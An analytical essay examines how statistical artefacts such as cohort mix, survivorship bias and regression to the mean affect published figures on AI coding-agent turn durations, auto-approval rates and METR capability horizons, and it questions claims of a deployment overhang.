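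The fall in value may have begun before November. It appears in a chapter on what had changed since then, but the marketing news site PPC Land dates the $49.3 figure to January 2025, and Anthropic's own discussion describes a decline since its first report. If the fall took thirteen months, one unusual week of newcomers explains less of it.

Meanwhile, the average value of tasks on the API rose, reaching $50.7 in February, according to PPC Land. Both trends could result from people moving the same work from Claude.ai to the API. Suppose a programmer whose tasks are worth $60 moves from Claude.ai, where the average is $49, to the API, where it is $50. The Claude.ai average falls and the API average rises, even though the value of the programmer's work hasn't changed.

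In the more extreme case of Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In an invented version of the Claude.ai figures, 40% of conversations are specialist work averaging $60 and 60% are casual requests averaging $42, for an overall average of $49.20. A few months later, the specialist average has risen to $61 and the casual average to $43, but casual use has grown so much that specialist work is down to 25% of conversations. The overall average has fallen to $47.50, even though both groups are bringing more valuable tasks.

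Whether this happened on Claude.ai is unknown, because the published averages do not track specialist and casual users separately. For Claude Code, Anthropic did publish trends by type of work, using a different measure of value, an estimate of what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Between October and April, the estimated value of the average session rose 27%, while it rose about 43% for sessions that built software, 34% for those that operated it and 32% for those that fixed it. A change in the mix of work therefore cannot explain the whole rise, and the overall figure understated the growth in these three kinds of work.

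A single gap can also be split into a part due to behaviour and a part due to the mix. Anthropic did this when it rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code conversations scored 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when asking for the same kind of output, and the rest came from people asking for different things. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork took 13 back-and-forth rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post took one human prompt.

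That comparison is between products, but the same method would work for October and January. Anthropic could calculate January's 99.9th percentile with each kind of task weighted as it was in October. Any remaining rise would come from longer turns within those kinds of task, though the cause could still be that different people were doing them.

### Turns, sessions and users

The mix also depends on what analysts count. Anthropic reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and that each prompt leads to around 10 actions on average. Such a session appears once in a list of sessions, about four times in a list of turns and about 40 times in a list of actions. Long, busy sessions therefore make up a larger share of the data when analysts count turns or actions instead of sessions.

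Suppose the invented mixture comes from 100 experienced users and 100 newcomers, who each run 20 turns a month. A tenth of the experienced users' turns are heavy and none of the newcomers' are, so the heavy share is 5% and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. The next month there are 200 newcomers, who use the agent just as the first 100 did. The experienced users now run 60 turns each, and a tenth of those are still heavy.

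The heavy share has risen to 6% and the 99.9th percentile to 47 minutes when counted by turn, but they have fallen to 3.3% and 40 minutes when every user gets equal weight. Both calculations are correct. Counting by turn is better for estimating how often long runs happen, and weighting users equally is better for describing how a typical person's work is divided.

The share of turns that are heavy also doesn't reliably show how many people are involved. If heavy users do only heavy work and each run ten times as many turns as the average other user, 5% of turns could come from about 0.5% of users. If they each run half as many, because each job takes so long, the same 5% would come from 9.5% of users. Heavy turns make up a much larger share of the agent's running time in the example, at 36%.

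Counting by session changes the tail again. If each session has four turns and an analyst records only the longest turn, the 99.9th percentile in the example is about 61 minutes, compared with 45 for single turns. A company that switched from turns to sessions between two reports could announce an increase of about a third even if usage had not changed.

Sampling by action affects comparisons between industries. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of agents' actions through the API. Anthropic cautions that this sampling over-represents work that takes many steps, such as repeated edits to files. If a coding job took 50 actions and every other job took five, coding could account for half of all actions but only one in eleven jobs.

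The same problem affects the apparent shift of coding from Claude.ai to the API. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, and the Economic Index labels them as distinct tasks. A programmer who switches to Claude Code can therefore remove one conversation from the Claude.ai count and add dozens of calls to the API count. Coding's share of API traffic would then grow faster than the amount of coding people do there.

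## What does following the same users over time reveal?

Cohort analysis removes the effect of newcomers by following only people who started using a product at the same time. The analyst has to define the cohort by something that never changes, such as the month of a person's first session. They then calculate the measure for the group in each later month and count how many members are still active. To compare cohorts, they match them by experience instead of by date. For example, it is fairer to compare October's joiners in January with January's joiners in April, because each group has then had three months of practice.

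### Experience, calendar date and starting date

Other things change as a cohort gains experience. If users who joined in October run longer turns in January, they may have learned to delegate, or they may have received a better model. Statisticians call the effect of experience an age effect, where age means time since joining. A period effect applies to all users from the same date, as the effect of a new model might. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people who joined at different times.

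Data on users' behaviour cannot fully separate these effects, because the starting date and the time since joining together fix the calendar date:

period = cohort + age

Someone who joined in 2024 and has two years' experience must be using the product in 2026. This table uses invented data to show the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, in minutes, for three cohorts of an agent's users.

| Year of joining | In 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026 |
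|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2025 | – | 20 | 30 |
| 2026 | – | – | 20 |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. Each year of experience may add 10 minutes, with nothing else having an effect. Or experience may have no effect, while better models add 10 minutes a year for everybody and each year's newcomers are 10 minutes more cautious than the last.

Countless other explanations fit the data equally well. Any explanation that fits will still fit after adding k minutes per year of experience and k per year of joining date, and subtracting k per calendar year. These adjustments cancel because a user's joining year plus their years of experience always equals the calendar year. More data of the same kind would not help. The analyst has to assume something, for example that successive cohorts are alike when they join, or use outside information such as the release dates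 of models.

The ambiguity applies only to steady trends. If turns suddenly lengthened in every cohort in the same month, experience would probably not be the cause, because each cohort would have a different amount of it.

### How Reddit's comments got longer while the average fell

In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) applied cohort analysis to Reddit, grouping users by the year of their first post. Their data covered 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014.

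Within each cohort, comments became longer after an initial drop, even though the average comment across all users became shorter over those years. The site's managers might have taken the overall decline as a sign of fading commitment. The table gives average comment length, presumably in characters, for four of the cohorts and for all users.

| Year | Joined 2008 | Joined 2009 | Joined 2010 | Joined 2011 | All users |
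|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 204 | 189 | 184 | – | 193 |
| 2011 | 211 | 199 | 184 | 167 | 182 |
| 2012 | 221 | 212 | 197 | 173 | 178 |
| 2013 | 225 | 214 | 199 | 177 | 174 |
| 2014 | 229 | 217 | 204 | 183 | 176 |

In a real case of Simpson's paradox, the overall average comment length fell from 193 to 176 while the 2008 cohort's average rose from 204 to 229. The overall average fell because later cohorts generally wrote shorter comments and had many more members.

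The rise within cohorts may not be due to experience alone. Between 2011 and 2012, average length rose by 10 for the 2008 cohort and by 13 for the 2009 and 2010 cohorts. The following year, the increases were only 4, 2 and 2. The cohorts had different amounts of experience but jumped in the same year, so something that happened on Reddit around 2012 explains the jump better than experience does. The steadier part of the rise could come from experience, the site or both.

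The longer active users had been on Reddit, the more they posted on average, but this was because less active people left, not because people became more active with experience. Barbosa and colleagues divided each cohort by how long its members eventually stayed. The people who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning, and their activity then held steady or declined slightly.

This is survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only those who stayed. A cohort gains no new members but still loses some, so the group that remains in its third year is different from the one that joined.

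Departures had the opposite effect on comment length. People who left early tended to write longer comments than those who stayed, so their departure lowered the average. Individual people's comments probably lengthened more than the table suggests, so an analyst can't assume that survivorship bias always exaggerates a trend.

People wrote more comments per submission the longer they stayed, whether or not they eventually left. For the 2008 and 2009 cohorts, the number of comments per submission more than doubled in the first year. Since users' total activity stayed level, Barbosa and colleagues infer that people were replacing submissions with comments.

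### Did Copilot's users change, or did different people arrive?

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) asked whether people change how they use a chatbot after adopting it. They examined use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The data did not identify users' first conversations, so they left out everyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and assumed that most of the rest were new.

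To measure overall use, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 1,000 conversations a day, 175,061 in total. To measure individual change, they followed 11,905 people through all their conversations in the period. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. They instead chose about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on at least 50 days. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation's purpose, its subject and whether Copilot had completed the task.

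Overall use changed a good deal in six months. The average length of users' sentences, a rough measure of complexity, grew about 1.5-fold. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

Individual users changed much less than overall use did. Between the first and last quarters of a person's active days, the complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%. The corresponding changes in overall use were about three times as large. Messages per conversation rose overall but fell among people active on 11 to 25 days.

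The completion figures deserve the least weight. When Hicke and Tomlinson labelled 300 conversations from another dataset by hand, they agreed with each other on only 62%. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no definite task, for example when they typed only "Hi".

The study doesn't support attributing an exact share of the overall trend, such as two thirds, to new users. One person's active days might span only a few weeks of the six months. The sample of individuals also gives heavy users far more weight than they have among Copilot's users as a whole.

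The more direct evidence comes from people who were active on only one to four days. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped them by start date, and the differences between early and late starters matched the overall trend. Practice can't explain these differences, because none of these people had much experience. Changes to Copilot or the start of the school year could have contributed, since the groups used it at different times. But a strong effect of that kind should also have changed how existing users behaved, and their habits barely changed.

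The six-month window may still have made late arrivals look more distinctive than they were. Excluding everyone who had used Copilot between January and March removed most regular users from the April data. New regulars then accumulated over the summer. They wrote more complex messages from the start, so overall average complexity could have risen even if each month's newcomers had been alike.

The end of the window causes a related problem. Someone who joined in late September and later became a regular would have had time for only a few active days, so they would fall into the one-to-four-day group. Few people become regulars, so this effect is probably small. Neither problem weakens the finding that individuals changed little.

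Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and those differences were present from people's earliest conversations. If coding agents follow the same pattern, most people who run very long turns have done so from the start, and the tail grows mainly because more such people join. But Copilot in 2024 was a chatbot, and people may take longer to decide how much to trust an agent that edits their files.

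Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Changes within individuals were again usually smaller than changes in overall use. But WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. After filtering, it contained about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 per address, so most "users" have almost no history to follow.

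WildChat is also a poor guide to typical use because it is closer to the upper tail. On a scale where 0 means identical, its mix of purposes differed by 0.26 from that of Copilot's heavy users and by 0.34 from that of Copilot's light users. Repeated templates, which suggest automated use, make up 39% of the full dataset, though Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of them by stopping at September 2024.

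Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people and also found that users quickly settled into habitual ways of expressing requests. How much people explored at the start was strongly correlated with whether they kept using the chatbot, so those who stayed already differed from those who left. The agreement with Hicke and Tomlinson is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent because both used WildChat.

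### Does experience change how people use Claude?

Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that usage changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission at each step, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise Claude, from approving each action in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

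The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, which limits the differences between cohorts. But the group being measured shrinks as the number of sessions rises. Everyone who signed up contributes to the figure for beginners, while only those who reached 750 sessions contribute to the figure at that point. Anthropic published the study five months after the cut-off, so those users must have averaged about five sessions a day, which is probably far more than most users did.

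This difference in who contributes could explain the whole increase. Suppose a fifth of newcomers always use auto-approval in 40% of their sessions, and everyone else always uses it in 15%. The average among newcomers is then 20%. If only that fifth ever reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 40% by that point without any user changing their behavior.

Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people certainly changed their settings, but they may have done so on their first day. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people configuring the product to suit them as they get to know it. Calendar time may also contribute, since people reach their 750th session late in the period, when they have newer models.

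Anthropic could run the check that Barbosa and colleagues used on Reddit by looking up the first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750. If those people used auto-approval in 20% of their early sessions, they changed over time, but if they were already at 40%, they were different from the start.

Anthropic's staff are a steadier population than its customers. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with growing trust, but Claude also improved over those months, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

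Similar doubts apply to success rates on Claude.ai. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap shrank to about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, so part of the gap came from the choice of task. With further controls for model, type of use and country, the gap was about 4 points.

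These controls rule out some simple explanations, such as experienced users bringing easier tasks, but they do not show that anyone improved. Anthropic warns that early users chose to sign up early and may always have been different, for example because many were programmers. It also warns of an "inherent survivorship bias", because people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude are missing from the data.

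Users leaving could by itself produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%, for an average of 70%. If 30% of the less successful half and 70% of the more successful half still use Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is 74%.

Anthropic's June study of Claude Code makes such departures plausible. Anthropic rated people by how well they understood the task at hand, not by how long they had used Claude Code. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Some of those novices may have given up on the product too. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month and other factors, novice sessions reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions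 rated intermediate or higher. If early adopters understood their tasks better, that would explain part of their advantage over newcomers.

Anthropic said in March that it would be able to separate learning from cohort effects and survivorship more cleanly over time. The main findings listed in its June Economic Index do not include that separation.

### Choosing people on an extreme day

A group can also seem to change because of how the analyst chose its members. Someone's busiest day usually reflects both their normal habits and something temporary, such as a deadline or a long journey. If an analyst selects people based on such a day, they will on average be less extreme on other days, an effect called regression to the mean.

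It affects *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of the chatbot. Part of the study followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversations. People became "power users" on the first day they ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages and stayed in the group for the rest of the study.

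Suppose the average user sends 10 voice messages a day, and the correlation between one day's count and another's is 0.6. If someone joins the group on a day when they send 110, the best straight-line prediction for another day is

10 + 0.6 × (110 − 10) = 70

Their use would appear to have fallen by 36%, even if their habits were the same throughout.

The number of power users suggests that many of them joined the group on unusual days. Phang and colleagues kept only those who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000. On any one day, at least 5,000 of them were outside the top 1,000.

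Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues in conversations, such as pet names or signs of loneliness. For each person and each cue, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of that person's conversations that contained the cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed increases.

Because people were selected by number of messages and not by emotional content, regression to the mean would affect these slopes only indirectly. Someone might talk to ChatGPT all day after a breakup, making that day both unusually busy and unusually emotional. Later days would tend to be calmer, which may explain some of the downward slopes.

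Some of the upward slopes may be due to chance, since a line fitted to as few as 14 days of data is rarely perfectly flat. The analysis also excluded people with fewer than 14 days of use, roughly half of the power users, so it describes those who used ChatGPT most regularly. The small group with rising emotional use deserves attention, but the slopes alone can't show how many of those people were becoming more attached.

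Phang and colleagues do raise regression to the mean when discussing the 28-day randomised trial in the same study. Participants who began with high scores for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use tended to score lower at the end, and those who began with low scores tended to score higher. Dropout was a concern in the trial too, because only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it.

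One remedy is to ignore the day a person qualified and measure their starting level over the following weeks. If the temporary cause has passed by then, it no longer inflates the starting level.

Regression to the mean also works backwards in time. If Anthropic selected the users with the longest turns in January and looked up their turns from the previous October, the October turns would tend to be shorter even if nobody's habits had changed. A chart of these users' turn lengths would slope upwards and look like growth. Selecting users by the date they started avoids this, because that date does not depend on how long their turns were.

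### What would settle the cohort objection?

Anthropic could test the rise in Claude Code's 99.9th percentile turn duration by publishing the figure for fixed cohorts of users. Its auto-approval figures show that it can already link sessions to accounts. It would calculate the percentile for each month since October 2025 among everyone who first used Claude Code that month. It would then do the same for later cohorts and compare them all after the same number of months of use.

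A rise within the October cohort could still come from better models, so the figures should also be broken down by model version. Because old and new models are often available at the same time, this breakdown can help separate the effect of the model from other changes over time, which dates alone cannot do. If October's joiners ran longer and longer turns on the same model, a better model would not explain the rise, though other improvements to Claude Code might. People may save their hardest jobs for the newest model, so it would also help to compare the same users just before and after a release.

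Anthropic should also report how many members of each cohort were still active each month. The simplest way to check whether departures affected the trend is to calculate the series twice, once for everyone active in a given month and once for only those who stayed until the end. If the percentile rose among all active users but was flat among those who stayed, departures caused the rise.

Even users who stay can change the mix of turns, because the heaviest users may run more than before. An analysis that weights each user equally would show whether this had happened.

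Because tail percentiles are noisy in small groups, Anthropic might have to combine several months of joiners or add the 99th percentile.

If the tail rose among users who stayed, with the model unchanged and each person weighted equally, that would be strong evidence that users were giving Claude longer jobs. If the tail stayed flat within each cohort but started higher in each new one, growing trust among existing users would be a poor explanation for the rise in the published chart. More likely causes would be the kind of people joining or the product at the time they joined.

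## Do the longest runs show what a model can do?

Cohort data can show whose turns became longer, but not whether the agent achieved anything in the extra time. One checked success at a hard task proves that a model can do it, however unusual the user. If an agent rebuilds a payment system and the new version passes tests that the agent never saw, failures elsewhere don't undo that proof. A long run with no checked result proves very little. The agent may have built the payment system, kept rewriting the same broken function or waited for a server that had crashed.

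The amount of human help matters too. If the user corrected the plan six times, a successful run shows what the model can do with a skilled supervisor, but not that it could have succeeded alone.

Even a checked, unaided success is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of completing some job and users give it such jobs a million times. About ten attempts will succeed, giving those users impressive demonstrations to share. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5%. Showing that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 tasks in each band of task length. The tasks would also have to be highly diverse, since a narrow set could miss the kind the model fails at.

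Usage data are also a poor guide to the limits of a model's ability. METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and accepted that impressive one-off demonstrations are evidence of capability. But it warned that people mostly use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed. Usage data therefore leave out many tasks that the model would fail and some that it could do but nobody thought to try.

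### What the longest turns contain

Anthropic's chart does not show what happened during the longest turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has partial evidence on this from a different group of users. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering teams, combined its customers' Claude Code activity logs from spring 2026 with their records on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. The median turn lasted 1 minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94.

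The longest turns produced more code. Turns below the 90th percentile for length averaged 0.020 commits, or saved changes to the code, while those above the 99.9th averaged 0.404, about 20 times as many. Merged pull requests, proposed changes that a project has accepted, rose about 11-fold, from 0.016 to 0.178 per turn. The kinds of work were similar in every band, with slightly more new features and slightly less tidying of old code among the longest turns.

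Jellyfish Research concludes that long-running agents are more productive. That is true per turn, but the published figures suggest the opposite per minute. At least half of all turns last a minute or less and 95% last no more than eight, so the average turn below the 90th percentile can't be much above four minutes. Turns above the 99.9th percentile are therefore more than 20 times as long. Per minute, they produce roughly as many commits at best, and no more than about half as many merged pull requests.

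If each commit belongs to one turn, the averages also imply that at least six in ten of the longest turns produced no commit and at least eight in ten produced no merged pull request. Some of those turns may still have succeeded, because the user may have committed the work later or only wanted an analysis. But an analyst who counted every turn above 94 minutes as successful autonomous work would include many with no recorded result.

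Some of the time in the longest runs was spent waiting. In a small sample of these runs, Jellyfish Research found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated system to build and test its code. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish also used the text of commits and pull requests to work out why 341 of the longest sessions that built new features took so long. It attributed the length of work on user interfaces and data pipelines mainly to idle waits, while work on logins and permissions had the lowest share of idle time. These findings don't show what fraction of the whole tail is waiting.

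The 94 minutes may include idle time because of how Jellyfish defines a turn. A turn ends just before the user's next input, or when the session ends, and its "wall minutes" include idle gaps. If those gaps include time after the agent has finished, a five-minute job could be recorded as an hour because the user went to lunch before replying. SyFI, a University of Washington project that publishes traces of coding agents, avoids this by timing only up to the agent's final response, though its measure still includes time spent waiting for tools. Jellyfish also records active minutes, and percentiles of those would show how much of the 94 minutes was idle.

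Supervision fell as turns became longer. In 83% of the longest turns, the human was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a minute spent typing an instruction is half of a two-minute exchange but about 1% of a 95-minute one, even if the user watches the screen equally closely in both.

Jellyfish's customers are companies that pay for engineering analytics, so they may not resemble Claude Code's users as a whole. The output figures include only those with linked GitHub accounts. The logs also don't distinguish a user who interrupts the agent from one who supplies more information, or directly identify runs that a script started. Jellyfish labels its output data as interactive use but says it has not tried to infer which runs were automated. Automated runs, the later dates and the different definition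 of a turn could each help explain why its 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's.

### How duration changes without ability

Even if an agent never waited, the length of its turns would depend on how fast it generates text. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If a 45-minute turn consists of 30 minutes of generating text and 15 minutes of running tests, Fast Mode would shorten it to 27 minutes, though the model and the finished work would be the same.

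Speed also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Latent Space relayed a comparison in which Opus 4.6 completed a task in 16 seconds in Claude Code and 9 seconds in a rival harness.

A better model can make turns shorter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% with a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If users switched from Sol to Astra for the same jobs, turn duration would fall by almost half while ability improved.

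Subagents have a similar effect. An hour of work that divides into four independent parts can take about 15 minutes if four subagents run at once. People can also run several main agents side by side, which increases the total work done without lengthening any turn. The heaviest user in METR's transcripts averaged at least 2.32 main agents at a time, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six staff.

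Questions also affect turn duration, because a turn ends when Claude stops to ask one. A 40-minute job with a question halfway through counts as two 20-minute turns. If an update made Claude guess instead of asking, the same job would count as one 40-minute turn. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Hard jobs therefore tend to be split into shorter turns, which makes them harder to detect by turn duration.

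### Would a better model make the tail jump?

The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic took this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements had contributed to the rise.

The argument works only if people switch to new models quickly and immediately give them longer jobs. Suppose that in the earlier invented mixture, where 5% of turns are heavy, heavy turns average 6.4 minutes with an old model and 11.5 with a new one. The 99.9th percentile is then 25 minutes if everyone uses the old model, 32 if a quarter of turns use the new one, 38 at a half, 42 at three quarters and 45 if everyone uses the new one. If users switched at an even pace over three months, the chart would show a smooth climb caused entirely by a better model.

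Claude Code's users probably switch faster than that, and Anthropic's seven-day average would only spread a sudden jump over a week. So the smooth rise is reasonable evidence against a large jump that reached everyone at once. It is weaker evidence against capability being the cause, because people may need weeks to learn what a new model can do. In that case the rise would depend on both capability and trust, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to only one of them.

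Separating turns by model gives a better view. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. The figure for the newer Opus 4.7 began lower in mid-March, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Pooling the models could easily have hidden that spike. In the same kind of invented mixture, if Opus 4.7 had made up a tenth of turns at its peak, the combined figure would have risen only from 85 minutes to about 95.

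Jellyfish's headline for this result described new models as "increasing the time agents can run", and it suggested that users explore a new model and learn to trust it until long runs become stable. But run lengths for Opus 4.7 settled within the range of Opus 4.6, so the data show a temporary rise at most. If users had learned that the new model could handle much longer jobs, the increase should have lasted, unless something else was making the agent faster and so shortening its runs.

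Early adopters are a likely explanation for the spike. People who try a model in its first days tend to be enthusiasts, and they may bring tasks the previous model couldn't do. They are also fewer in number, which makes the 99.9th percentile noisy. Both effects fade as ordinary users switch to the new model.

If the heaviest users had left Opus 4.6 for Opus 4.7, the older model's tail should have fallen. It held steady, which counts slightly against this explanation, but a range of 70 to 100 minutes is wide enough to hide a modest fall. Jellyfish could test the explanation by comparing the same people's turns on both models during the weeks when they used both.

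### Five human hours and 42 minutes

METR measures capability more directly, because its tests check whether the agent succeeded. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. Each AI agent then makes six independent attempts. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

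ln(p/(1−p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic compared this estimate with the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn durations, which is about 42 minutes. METR's figure is based on how long tasks take humans, while Anthropic's is the time Claude Code itself spends working.

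| Measure | What it times | Does the work have to succeed? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 99.9th percentile turn | The agent's elapsed time until it stops | No | About 42 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, 99.9th percentile turn | Elapsed time until the user's next input, including idle gaps | No | 94 minutes |
| METR, horizon of Opus 4.5 | A skilled person's working time on the task | Yes, half the time | 4 hours 49 minutes |

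A time horizon measures task difficulty, so it does not show how long an agent can keep running. Jellyfish confuses the two when it infers from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for four hours by the end of 2026.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 worked about seven times as fast as a person, a task at its horizon would take around 42 minutes, and the apparent gap between the two figures would disappear. Given METR's confidence interval, the speed needed to close the gap could be from about 2.6 to 29 times a person's. Without a measurement of the model's speed on those tasks, the comparison can't show whether users are holding it back.

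A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every five-hour task. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore make sense for someone to delegate all of their work to the agent or none of it, depending on which of these tasks the work resembles.

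METR reports that its horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measure in March 2025, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Claude Code's three-month rise from 25 minutes to 45 looks similar, but those figures measure elapsed time, so the similarity is not evidence that both rises had the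 same cause.

The growth in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

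Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate this relationship, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

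### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, usage data would understate capability, and autonomy could increase quickly without a new model, because people changed their settings or habits.

The comparison with METR only weakly supports this, for the reasons above. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it did "not attempt to reason across these metrics", but in the main text it wrote that the two together suggest that the latitude users give models lags behind what the models can handle.

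The idea is still plausible, because Claude Code asks for approval by default, and a default set for cautious beginners will sometimes hold back a capable model. But whether a model "can handle" a task depends on how reliable it needs to be. If a model completes half of all five-hour tasks, the user has to find out which ones failed. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the chance of success is 98% or more. On such a task, a user may be right to check the agent's work every few minutes.

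Some users may already ask for more than the models can reliably do. In the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, about a quarter of people on personal plans sent at least one request in May 2026 that the rating model estimated would take a person eight hours or more. That is well beyond Opus 4.5's horizon, but newer models were available by then, and the study did not establish how many of those requests succeeded.

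Results from real work also suggest that benchmark horizons overstate how much people can delegate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which Naam estimated from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If those figures are right, users who give models little autonomy may have judged them well.

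Naam's comparison has its own weakness, because research at an AI company is probably harder and less clearly specified than most programming. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If a model's success rate declines slowly with task length, the model can finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fall below 80% on 15-minute tasks.

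The strongest evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff, because their data include outcomes. As their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as one would expect if some of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary.

One would also expect this if the model had simply improved. An overhang is unused ability in an existing model, so a test for one has to hold the model fixed. Anthropic could take jobs that users had supervised closely, rerun them with the same model unsupervised, and have programmers check the results.

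The internal figures are also less precise than they look. Anthropic had Claude sort sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each succeeded, but Anthropic reported only the change for the hardest level. A doubled success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and the model would need very different amounts of supervision in each case. Automated judges can also overestimate success. The one METR used on its staff's transcripts tended to count a session as a success when the user left without complaining.

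The number of interventions is an average per session, so it depends on how people divide their work into sessions. If staff had made their sessions 39% shorter but intervened just as often per hour, the average would have fallen from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean less human work. METR expects that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer.

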